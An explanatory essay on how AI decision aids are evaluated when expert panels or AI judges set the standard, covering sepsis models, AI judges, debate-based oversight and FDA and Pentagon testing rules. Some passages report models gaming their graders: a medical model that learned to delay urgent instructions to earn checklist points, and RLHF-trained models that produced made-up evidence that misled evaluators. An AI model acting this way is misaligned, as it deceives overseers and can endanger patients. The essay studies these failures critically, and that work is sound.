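Suppose a hospital's specialists are wrong about 10 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A system that copies them perfectly is right about 90 cases but scores 100% when the specialists grade it. A second system is right about 88 of the 90 cases the specialists got right and corrects eight of their 10 mistakes. It is right about 96 cases but matches the specialists on only 90, so it scores lower than the first system despite being more accurate.

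A system can also be trained on a definition that is later used to test it. Mass General Brigham trained its copy of the second version of Epic's sepsis model on Sepsis-3 labels from about 250,000 of its own past visits. Dutta and colleagues then tested it on 198,494 later visits against Sepsis-3 and two other definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Visits counted as sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
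| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The model's AUROC was highest for SEP-1, even though it had not been trained on that definition. More than a fifth of the patients who met SEP-1 died in hospital, so they may have been sicker and easier to recognise. Flagged patients were most likely to have sepsis under Sepsis-3, at least partly because the most patients meet that definition.

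The larger problem is that testing a model against Sepsis-3 cannot reveal errors in Sepsis-3 itself. Dutta and colleagues note that, judged against a review of medical records, its criteria for infection are less specific than those of the Adult Sepsis Event, so they include more patients who do not have an infection. A model that learns to flag these patients will be marked correct under Sepsis-3. Using a second definition can expose the error, though here all three definitions drew on the same hospitals' records. A review of a sample of charts by physicians from elsewhere would be a more independent check.

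### How an AI judge works

An AI judge receives the case, the system's answer and a list of criteria, sometimes with a reference answer or graded examples. It may return a verdict on each criterion, give the answer an overall score or pick the better of two answers. The trial team usually compares the judge's verdicts with clinicians' on a small sample, then has it grade thousands of answers.

The standard depends on the system when the model judging the answers learned from much the same text as the system, or when one is a version of the other. If both have learned the same error about a drug, the judge will approve the system's bad advice. HealthBench, for example, uses an OpenAI model as its grader, so when it tests an OpenAI system, the same company made both.

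Judges may also prefer a familiar style. Abou Mrad and colleagues list preferences for longer answers and for answers from a judge's own model family among the known biases. They cite a study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which found that language models recognise and favour their own text. But in one recent medical evaluation, a jury of language models scored diagnoses from their own developers' models no higher than others.

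The measured size of an improvement can depend on which model judges the answers. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study of an instruction meant to stop medical models from giving confident answers without enough evidence. The instruction reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points when one model judged the answers, but by 13.1 points when the judge came from another model family. It also lowered the share of correct diagnoses by between 2 and 58 points, depending on the model tested, so a team that looked only at the safety score would have missed the drop in diagnostic accuracy.

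### The unsafe answers that judges passed

The most worrying clinical result that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite comes from a 2026 study by Gershon and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*. The study tested AI judges on answers from a pediatric decision-support system. When asked for a simple pass or fail, the judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

The same judges agreed with physicians when rating safety on a graded scale. Overall agreement can be high even if a judge misses nearly every unsafe answer, because such answers are usually rare. If 50 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, a judge that passes all the safe ones and 45 of the unsafe ones agrees with physicians 95.5% of the time. A trial report therefore needs to include the share of unsafe answers the judge caught.

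Other AI judges did much better in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. They caught 77% to 85% of the items that clinicians had agreed carried "high potential for harm", though this means that even the best missed 15%. The task and criteria differed from those in Gershon's study, and the judges chose among several grades instead of pass or fail. The 89% to 100% figure therefore isn't a general error rate for AI judges, but it does show that a team cannot assume its own judge is safe without testing it.

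Judges seem to have particular trouble with what an answer leaves out. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of eight judge designs on AI-written notes on patients' visits. The judges were good at detecting added or altered facts, but little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed. Telling them to check for completeness did not help much. Their performance partly recovered when they had to look in the note for each fact from the conversation.

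If the model that writes the notes tends to leave out instructions, such as to go to hospital if chest pain returns, and the judge tends not to notice the omissions, the score will stay high no matter how many notes the judge grades.

### The case for AI judges

The strongest argument for AI judges is that clinicians cannot read everything. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that one company's software drafts notes for more than a million medical visits a week. If a physician needed three minutes to review each note, a million notes would take 50,000 hours, which is a week's work for more than 1,200 full-time physicians. Without an AI judge, clinicians would realistically often review only a tiny sample or nothing at all.

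AI judges can also be more consistent than people. A judge whose version and instructions stay fixed applies the same criteria to thousands of answers, whereas MYCIN's graders sometimes gave different marks to identical treatments. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, describes errors that an AI judge caught and human reviewers had missed.

On many tasks, LLM judges agree with physicians about as often as physicians agree with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas report that both kinds of agreement ranged from 55% to 75% in HealthBench. They also cite a study in which a jury of language models had a reliability of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. On questions from surgical patients, the judge in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* matched the physicians' standard 93.1% of the time.

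The results for eye-care answers in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* are mixed in an informative way. Kappa was higher between the judge and a senior ophthalmologist than between two doctors on accuracy, but lower on completeness:

| Quality of the answer | Judge and senior ophthalmologist | Two doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Completeness | 0.44 | 0.57 |

This fits the evidence that judges overlook omissions. It also suggests using them for some criteria and people for others.

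However, similar levels of agreement do not make a judge and a physician interchangeable. Suppose each wrongly passes 10 of 100 bad answers. If the physician's misses are scattered, a second physician will catch most of them. If the judge passes the 10 answers that contain the system's most common mistake, a related judge will probably pass them too. Abou Mrad and colleagues note that the judges in Gershon's study agreed with one another more than with physicians, and that panels of several models agreed with the physicians no more than the best single judge did.

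### When the score changes the system

Circularity gets worse if developers use a judge's scores to improve the system. If a team tries 50 versions of an instruction and keeps the one that scores highest, it will select for good answers, but also for mistakes that the judge doesn't detect. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that the judge then becomes part of the treatment it was supposed to measure.

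In one study, researchers trained a medical model to earn points from a checklist. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling an ambulance, and make up the lost points with extra advice. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by physicians' criteria that were not used in training. The study did not measure harm to patients, but a patient might stop reading before reaching the decisive instruction.

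Human graders can cause the same problem if developers keep revising a system to satisfy one panel. AI judges make it more likely because they are cheap enough to consult thousands of times. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, and in 13 of them no human experts had validated the judges.

### How to check for circularity

A trial team can start by fixing the standard before anyone sees the system's answers. For an alert, that means running it silently and counting only the predictions it makes before doctors act. For an AI judge, that means settling the model version, the instructions and the criteria. In one audit of commercial note-writing software, changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

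The next step is to bring in graders with no connection to the system, such as specialists from another hospital who follow a different guideline, or a judge model from another developer. *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines* used one judge model whose developer had no model in the trial. Three other judge models graded every answer except those from their own developers' models. Dietitians also rated responses without knowing which model had written each one.

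Outside AI judges remove any preference for a developer's own models, but they may have learned the same errors as the system from the same medical websites. Outside experts may disagree with the system because local practice differs, as Watson's results in Denmark showed. The team would have to examine these disagreements before calling them errors.

The most direct check is to plant errors that the system could share with the source it learned from, and see whether the graders object. The team might delete a warning from a good answer, or insert outdated advice that was still in the guideline when the system learned from it. If the graders pass most of the planted errors, a high score from them is little evidence that the system's recommendations are correct.

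Planted errors reveal only the problems that somebody thought of, so the team also needs independent experts to review a random sample of the answers that passed. If they review 300 and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors among passed answers is probably below 1%. Reviewing only the disagreements, as the tumour board in Bengaluru did, would miss cases where both sides made the same error.

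If a team can't obtain an independent standard, it can still report how often the system matched the standard it had. Mermel recommends calling such a result "agreement" with a named comparison rather than "accuracy".

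## Can judges grade a system that is better than they are?

When an expert panel is wrong about a case, it marks a correct recommendation as a mistake. This hardly matters while the system is much worse than the panel, because the system's mistakes cause most of their disagreements. Once the system makes fewer mistakes than the panel, the panel's mistakes cause most of the disagreements, but the trial still counts every disagreement against the system.

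### How the panel's mistakes change the score

Take a trial of yes-or-no recommendations, such as whether to operate, in which every case has a right answer. Let *s* be the share of cases the system gets wrong and *e* the share the panel gets wrong, and assume that their mistakes are independent. The system and the panel agree when both are right. They also agree when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give. The expected rate of agreement, *A*, is therefore:

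A = (1 − s)(1 − e) + se

If the panel is wrong about 10% of cases, four systems would score as follows.

| System | Cases it gets wrong | Agreement with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0% | 90% |
| Wrong half as often as the panel | 5% | 86% |
| Wrong as often as the panel, independently | 10% | 82% |
| Copies the panel, mistakes included | 10% | 100% |

The last two systems are wrong equally often, but their scores are 18 points apart.

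In 1,000 cases, the answer from the system with a 5% error rate would differ from the panel's about 140 times. The system would be right in 95 of those cases and the panel in 45. In five other cases both would make the same error, so nobody would notice it.

A trial team that knows *e* can work backwards from the score. Multiplying out the formula gives A = 1 − e − s(1 − 2e), and so:

s = (1 − e − A) / (1 − 2e)

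For a score of 86% and a panel that is wrong 10% of the time, this is (0.90 − 0.86) / 0.80, or 5%.

The team, however, rarely knows *e*. The same score of 86% implies that the system is wrong 10% of the time if the panel's error rate is 5%, and never wrong if the panel's error rate is 14%. If the team assumes 15%, the formula gives a negative error rate, which shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. Even with the right value of *e*, a trial of 200 cases would leave a margin of about six points either way, so the team could not distinguish this system from a perfect one.

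Shared mistakes are a bigger problem. Suppose the system and the panel each get 10 of 100 cases wrong, and they make the same mistake in five of them. They disagree about 10 cases, so the system scores 90%, and the correction gives it an error rate of zero. Some shared mistakes are likely whenever the system and the panel learned from the same textbooks and guidelines.

The formula also assumes that the panel is as likely to approve bad advice as to reject good advice. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method for AI judges that uses separate rates for how often the judge passes good answers and how often it passes bad ones. To measure those rates directly, the team needs some cases whose right answers it knows by other means.

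Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, no method of correcting the judge's errors can reduce the number of cases with known answers required by more than half. A trial that would need 1,000 such cases without a judge would still need at least 500 with one.

Training an AI judge on experts' marks does not avoid the problem either. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) recommends training the judge on physician-scored examples if it does not agree with physicians well enough. This makes grading much cheaper, but a system that is better than the physicians would still lose points where it disagrees with them.

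### Signs that experts are falling behind

In 2025 OpenAI asked physicians to write the best replies they could to some of HealthBench's health questions. Some physicians worked alone, while others could build on replies from AI models. The physicians improved on replies from September 2024 models but, on average, did not improve on replies from April 2025 models.

This result is about writing answers rather than grading them, and the scores came from physicians' checklists, so physicians as a group could still describe what a good reply contains. The physicians who wrote the answers may also have stopped looking for improvements once they had a fluent draft. In *Editing with AI* (2025), a separate study of replies to patients' questions, most doctors made only minimal edits to an AI draft, and one worried that such drafts "can manipulate our thinking".

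In *NewsBench*, a study closer to the grading problem, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had specialists with fact-checking experience decide whether claims in AI-written news answers were true, then compared an AI judge's verdicts with theirs. The specialists agreed with one another only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39 (alpha corrects for chance much as kappa does).

Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge had marked false and the specialists had marked true. They found that the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in 60% of these disputes. One answer stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The published figures imply that the specialists had agreed with about 62% of the AI judge's "false" verdicts, and that about 85% counted as correct or defensible after the review.

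The 60% probably overstates the AI judge's performance. The specialists were told to mark a claim false only if the evidence clearly contradicted it, and to mark ambiguous claims true. Under that rule, the specialists were right about the ambiguous claims, but Wilde and colleagues do not separate those from the AI judge's correct verdicts. They report no similar review of claims that the AI judge had passed and the specialists had rejected, so the review could only raise the AI judge's score. They also don't say whether the reviewers knew which verdict came from the AI judge. Still, some of the errors originally attributed to the AI judge were the specialists' mistakes.

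The best-known recommendation that experts doubted at first is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone so far from the edge of the board that professional commentators suspected a mistake. The program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would have chosen that move. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

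A trial that scored AlphaGo by concordance, or agreement with expert players, would have marked move 37 wrong. AlphaGo's win does not prove the move was right, since it might have won with an ordinary move too. Go has exact rules, so strong programs can test the move by playing on from the same position thousands of times, with move 37 and with the alternatives, and comparing the results, but nobody can replay a patient's treatment or a war this way.

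### Wrong answers that convince people

An expert who can't check an answer may judge it by how convincing it sounds. Developers often train language models by rewarding answers that people rate highly, or that a program predicts they would rate highly. If people rate some wrong answers highly, the model can learn to produce more of them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text, which they could consult. In the other, 10 students had 10 minutes to judge a computer program and could run their own tests on it. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

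| Task | Before training on approval | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions about a text, reward designed for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models gave correct answers about as often after training as before, but people found their made-up evidence more believable, and their arguments had fewer obvious mistakes. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote.

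Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code behind this study. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that training had cut the texts so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward program did not receive the text at all. Under these conditions, training could make the model's answers more convincing but not more accurate.

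When researchers reran one of the three set-ups with the full texts and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the misleading effect disappeared. They did not rerun the other two or repeat the tests on people, and they do not dispute that training on approval can teach a model to mislead.

The original study is therefore weak evidence about what ordinary training does, but better evidence about graders. Whatever led the trained models to write as they did, graders who had the text in front of them and were paid more for correct verdicts still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers when given three minutes to check.

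Other studies have similar findings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a test involving product recommendations, the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements that mislead. For *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), Robinson, Williams and colleagues staged 192 debates between people and language models on a British political topic. The models led when members of the public judged who was more persuasive, but did substantially worse under a formal procedure for deciding who had won on logic.

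Feedback helps people resist bad advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a series of reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an assistant with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a record of being wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant with the good record persuaded them 38% of the time and the one with the bad record 48%.

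A panel that never learns how its cases turned out is in the same position as the participants who got no feedback. Specialists know far more about their field than these participants knew about the puzzles, which the researchers chose because they were hard. But that advantage shrinks in cases where the system knows more than the specialists do.

### Checking an answer instead of producing one

Judges do not always need to be as capable as the system. It takes a while to find two prime numbers whose product is 9,991, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 97 × 103 works.

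Machine-checked proofs are the extreme case. A system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the previous ones. The check is equally reliable whether the author is a student or a system far better than any mathematician. People only have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, which can be difficult but is usually much easier than finding the proof.

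Few recommendations come with a proof, but judges can check parts of them. A pharmacist can confirm that a dose suits the patient's kidneys, and a planner can confirm that an aircraft has enough fuel for its route. These checks work even for a decision that nobody will face again, because they don't depend on records of earlier cases.

Partial checks can rule out a bad plan without showing that a plan is the best one. For the violinist with suspected meningitis, a pharmacist could verify that drug A was safe at the recommended dose, but not that A alone was better than A with B. Such checks can also give false confidence, as they did for the students whose tests passed faulty programs.

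### Giving the judge a critic

When judges can't check an answer on their own, another system can point out where to look. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a second copy of it criticised each answer. A weaker model then decided whether the answer was right. In one pairing, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, compared with 62.5% for the model it judged.

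In three of the five pairings, judges who also heard from a critic scored 7 to 16 points higher than judges who heard only from the model defending its answer. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. A single critique produced nearly all of the gain, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critique to read. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic has to be better than the judge, and that the judge has to verify each criticism. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and code and puzzles have answers that a judge can test, while it is harder to verify whether an operation was worth its risks.

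Debate has a smaller effect with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between two statements about little-known technologies, before and after reading a debate between two copies of an AI model, each defending one statement. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, which heard from a single AI adviser assigned to defend either the true or the false statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

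The judges who read a debate were still wrong about two times in five, compared with one in two for a coin toss. They had also started from a lower point, because the researchers deliberately included many people with mistaken beliefs. The two groups' final scores differ by only nine points, which could be chance in groups of this size. A weighted vote among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but in most settings it brought no comparable gain.

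A decision aid usually resembles a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which studies a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, cites earlier experiments in which judges made many of their errors because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. A hospital could add a critic to challenge the aid's recommendations, but a critic built on the same model may overlook the same things.

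Another approach is to reduce a dispute to a few points that the judge can verify. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that this improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. If two aids disagree about the violinist, the dispute might depend on how common the rare bacterium is in her city, which the laboratory can look up. If it depends instead on how much risk she would accept to protect her hearing, someone has to ask her.

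All these gains are averages over many questions with known answers. A commander who hears two systems argue over one plan may be somewhat more likely to choose correctly, but cannot tell whether that particular debate was misleading.

### Tests that need no answer key

Someone who doesn't know the right answer can still detect some mistakes. If two experts give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) builds a system of alarms on this observation in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*. If two AI judges disagree on 30 of 100 yes-or-no cases, they have made exactly 30 mistakes between them on those cases, so at least one judge has made 15 or more. A trial team that requires 90% accuracy from every judge then knows that at least one has failed, but not which one.

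The same reasoning gives a minimum for the panel's error rate. Pairs of MYCIN's graders disagreed on whether a prescription was acceptable about 40.9% of the time. If each prescription had a right verdict, every disagreement involved one mistake, so the average grader was wrong at least 20% of the time. The true figure could be much higher, because mistakes that both graders made don't show up as disagreements. As Corrada-Emmanuel points out, even two experts who always agree could both be right about everything or both be wrong about everything.

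A team can also test one system against itself by rewording a case or changing the order of the options. If the recommendation changes but the relevant facts don't, at least one answer was wrong. The test works even for a decision that will never recur. A doctor's software could submit the violinist's chart 20 times, with the findings in a different order each time, and warn the doctor if the advice varied.

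Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how much such a test can reveal. They gave two leading models finance exam questions and financial calculations, varied in up to 10 ways, such as by translating them, rewording them or adding distractions.

| Answers across the variations | Observations | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highly consistent | 20,792 | 6% |
| Less consistent | 2,378 | 34% |

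So an inconsistent answer was a useful warning. But most answers were consistent, and these included 60% of all the wrong ones. For more than three-quarters of those wrong answers, the model gave the same answer to every variation. Adding a second model did not solve the problem, because the two models shared consistent mistakes about 3.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

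If the violinist's chart produces the same advice 20 times, her doctors have learned only that the system is not guessing.

### Rechecking the disputes blind

The trial team could also ask new experts whether the system or the panel was wrong. To avoid the weaknesses of the news study, the team would put both answers in the same format, hide which came from the system, and include disputes in both directions. The new experts would also need more time or information than the panel had. Otherwise, there would be little reason to expect them to do better.

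In the example with 1,000 cases, such a review would cover the 140 disputes. Reviewers who were always right would side with the system in 95 of them, or 68%. The team could then replace the misleading score of 86% with a much more accurate estimate.

The review should also include a large random sample of agreements, because only five of the 860 agreements in the example are shared mistakes. A sample of 100 would most likely contain one or none.

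The reviewers may also share the panel's mistakes. Suppose 60 of the panel's 95 mistakes in the disputes came from an outdated guideline that the reviewers also follow. They would then side with the panel in 105 of the 140 disputes and conclude that the system was usually wrong. If Elangovan and colleagues are right about adjudicators, a reviewer's verdict is only one more opinion. It carries more weight if the reviewers have to cite evidence that the panel didn't consider, such as a trial published after the guideline.

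There may be no time to review an urgent decision, and a single verdict would be weak evidence. The record of past reviews is more useful. If blind reviewers have preferred the system's antibiotic recommendations in most earlier disagreements, a doctor has some reason to take its next surprising one seriously.

### Letting a later fact decide

A trial team can also test experts and the system against the same later outcome, so that the experts don't decide which answers are correct. Prostate cancer grading is an example. Pathologists grade how aggressive the cancer appears in a tissue sample, and that grade influences treatment.

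Researchers can test an AI system that grades cancer against pathologists' opinions. *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, the protocol for such a study, uses one principal pathologist's readings as its main reference standard and other pathologists' readings to measure how much the pathologists disagree. If the principal pathologist graded a dangerous cancer as mild and the AI system recognised the danger, the study would count the AI system's grade as an error.

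Alternatively, researchers can follow the patients for years and see whose grades better predicted which cancers returned or proved fatal. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Conventional Methods for NCCN Risk Stratification*, a review of studies from 2020 to 2025, found several in which AI grading or tissue analysis equalled or beat expert pathologists or standard risk tools at predicting long-term outcomes. A system can score higher than the pathologists in this kind of study because both are judged by what happened to the patients rather than by the pathologists' opinions.

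Treatment complicates the comparison between grades and survival. If a pathologist's high grade leads to surgery that cures the patient, the grade will look too pessimistic, which is another case of selective labels. Survival also tests only a prediction about the cancer, so a system could predict perfectly and still recommend operations that some patients would not want.

The results take years to arrive, but they can still help with the next patient because that patient will resemble many earlier ones. A war plan against a new enemy has no similar earlier cases to draw on.

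### When "the experts were wrong" is an excuse

If experts can be wrong about a system that is better than they are, its developer can blame them for any bad result. AlphaGo's match against Lee shows why that is risky. In the fourth game, Lee found an unexpected move, and AlphaGo replied with several moves that again looked like mistakes. This time they were mistakes, and AlphaGo lost, so an observer who had learned from move 37 to trust every strange move would have been wrong.

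A trial team can test a developer's excuse that the system disagrees with the panel because the system is better. In a yes-or-no trial, the error rates of the system and the panel must add up to at least the rate of disagreement. If they disagree on 30% of cases, the system can be nearly perfect only if the panel is wrong on nearly 30%. The team can give the panel similar cases with known answers. If the panel is wrong on only 5% of those, the system must be wrong on at least 25% of the trial's cases.

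A system that makes fewer mistakes than the panel must be right in more than half of their disputes. Shared mistakes don't change this, because they never cause a dispute. If competent reviewers who don't know which answer is the machine's usually side with the panel, the claim that the system is better has failed. The trial team should choose the reviewers and the rules before it sees the scores, and publish the original score beside the revised one. Otherwise a developer can keep asking for reviews until one is favourable.

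For a one-off decision, the burden of proof should depend on this record. If reviewers have sided with the experts in 80 of the last 100 disputes, a commander who receives a strange plan should assume that the experts' objections are right, unless the system can point to something they can check. If reviewers have usually sided with the system, the commander should look more closely at its plan before rejecting it. If there is no record, the commander should not follow the system just because experts have sometimes been wrong about other systems.

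## Who has the authority to set the standard?

In most trials of decision aids, the reference standard is chosen by the trial team, which often includes the developer. Regulators and journals mostly ask the team to explain its choices. The few rules that govern the choice usually specify who may run the test or what kind of comparison it must make, not which answers are correct.

### What the FDA asks of developers

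In the United States, a company that wants to sell an AI medical device usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company designs the study, picks the reference standard and submits the results. FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends that the company explain how it arrived at the reference standard, how uncertain that standard is, and how it handled cases that had no clear answer. If clinicians supplied the answers, the company should describe their qualifications, their instructions and how they settled disagreements. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a handbook chapter for regulatory specialists, also treats the number of experts as important.

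The FDA requests this disclosure but doesn't say that three specialists are enough, or that a biopsy is always a better standard than a vote. In its guidance, "should" means recommended, not required, and a company may propose another method that satisfies the law. But the agency can ask for more evidence or refuse permission, so a company has a stronger reason to satisfy the FDA's reviewers than an author has to satisfy a journal's readers.

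Some devices also face binding rules. One regulation, cited in FDA guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images, requires the developer to show that people read the images better with the software than without it. The regulation specifies this comparison, but the developer still has to establish which patients were really ill. The guidance recommends that the clinicians who decide this not also be readers in the study, since they would be judging their own readings.

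A new device can also reach the market by being "substantially equivalent" to an older one with the same intended use, even if the older one has no AI. That gives the developer a reason to reuse the older device's standard, even if a better one now exists.

Many decision aids never come before the FDA. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The hospital that buys such an aid may be the only outside party that asks how the developer tested it.

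### What authors have to report

STARD-AI (2025) and DECIDE-AI (2022) are checklists for researchers who publish studies of medical AI. STARD-AI extends an older checklist, STARD, and covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. It requires researchers to describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, explain why they chose it, and state whether the people who applied it knew the system's results. DECIDE-AI covers the first small-scale use of a decision aid with real patients. It asks researchers to report how often users agreed with the aid, why they didn't follow its advice when they disagreed, what errors occurred, and who funded the study.

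Neither checklist has the force of law, although a journal can require one for publication. Neither specifies who should set the standard, so a team could use two of its own employees as the expert panel and comply fully, as long as it disclosed this.

Studies often do not report who set the reference standard or how. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* covers 32 studies of START, a method for sorting disaster casualties. The studies tested people, not AI, but they also had to choose a reference standard. About two-thirds gave no details of the standard they used. Nine relied on expert opinion, and five of those did not explain who the experts were or how they reached a consensus. Twenty-two of the 32 did not report their funding, and 12 had no statement about conflicts of interest.

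Without these details, a reader can't tell what "correct" means. A responder may be correct because she followed START's steps, or because the category she chose matched how urgently the casualty needed care. In one study of victims of a real train crash, START categories agreed poorly with criteria based on what later happened to the victims. A responder could therefore apply START perfectly and still score badly on the second measure, and "90% accurate" could refer to either.

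The STARD checklist has included an item on describing the reference standard since 2003, before any of the 32 studies appeared. Studies from 2017 onward described it no better than earlier ones. Many of them compared training methods or simulators, so their authors may not have thought a checklist for diagnostic tests applied.

### Committees that classify events

Drug trials have a stricter arrangement for outcomes that depend on judgement. In a trial that counts heart attacks, a doctor who knows that a patient is taking the new drug, and expects it to work, may be slower to call the patient's chest pain a heart attack. The sponsor can therefore set up an event committee, usually of specialists who are not treating the trial's patients. A charter, ideally written before the committee sees any cases, defines a heart attack and explains how members resolve disagreements. Staff remove anything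 from the records that would reveal the treatment, and the members then classify each event.

The charter sets the standard for that trial, and the committee's verdict overrides that of the patient's own doctor. The second Penda trial in Nairobi used a similar blinded review for possible safety problems.

Even an independent committee may be applying a definition that isn't independent. EXCEL, a trial funded by the stent maker Abbott, compared stents with bypass surgery for patients with a narrowed left main coronary artery. Under the trial's own definition, heart attacks around the time of the procedure were more common after surgery. Under a definition that international heart societies had agreed on, they were more common after stents. Cardiologists still argue about which definition is fairer. Both procedures damage some heart muscle, and blinding the committee could not have settled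 how much damage should count as a heart attack.

### The Pentagon's rules for testing AI

The Pentagon separates developmental testing, which helps engineers find faults while they build a system, from operational testing. According to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group POGO, operational testing is meant to find out whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its specifications. For AI, the Department of Defense covers developmental testing in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and operational testing in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024).

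Under the manual, testers must keep an independent set of cases that the developers never see and that shares no case with the developers' data. The set must include unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs. The testers should, however, get access to the developers' training data and technical details of the model. The separation isn't complete, because the programme manager, whose job is to deliver the system, works with the testers to establish a "trusted agent" who helps maintain the test cases.

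The manual defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions or classifications, and each programme works out further measures to suit its system and mission. The manual does not specify who decides what is correct. This omission causes little trouble for software that spots tanks in photographs, since somebody can usually establish whether a vehicle was a tank. But for software that recommends which tank to attack first, testers would still need a panel, a simulator or a rulebook to judge the answers.

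The 2024 manual also excludes generative AI, which the Pentagon planned to add once test methods had matured. The manual would therefore not cover a language model that drafts courses of action, although the Pentagon's general rules for operational testing could still apply.

### A sponsor's experiment and an operational test

The DASH organisers chose the problems, judged the plans and announced the percentages. An operational test of a major system divides these jobs among more people.

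| | Experiment run by the sponsor | Operational test of a major system |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To find out whether an idea is promising | To find out whether a system works for the units that will use it |
| Who runs it | The team that wants the technology | A military test agency separate from the developer |
| Who approves the plan | The sponsor | The Pentagon's independent test office |
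| Who receives an independent evaluation | Possibly nobody | Pentagon leaders and Congress |

US law also bars a contractor that helped develop a system from helping to set the criteria for assessing it in an operational test. The medical rules described above have no equivalent, and a device company usually proposes its own criteria.

Sponsors have good reason to run their own experiments, because software teams can try an idea within weeks and fix it overnight. Requiring outside graders and an approved plan would slow them down. But the scores from these experiments have not undergone the checks in the right-hand column.

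### The Pentagon's independent test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after failures such as the M16 rifle in Vietnam. Its director reports to the defence secretary and Congress. The office approves test plans for the systems on its oversight list and writes its own evaluations of the results.

DOT&E rarely rejects a test plan. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), it approved 87 that year and rejected one, because the programme lacked the resources to check its simulation models. It was more critical of the tests themselves. Of the 26 it reviewed, it judged 16 adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate, for reasons that included unvalidated models and too little data. It found only four of the 11 systems it could assess to be effective in operation. These figures cover weapons of all kinds, but they show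 that the office is willing to contradict the programmes it oversees.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* quotes his argument that it performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of weapons. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reports that authorised civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 within a month and had recovered to 45 by January 2026. The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173, partly because the office merged some entries.

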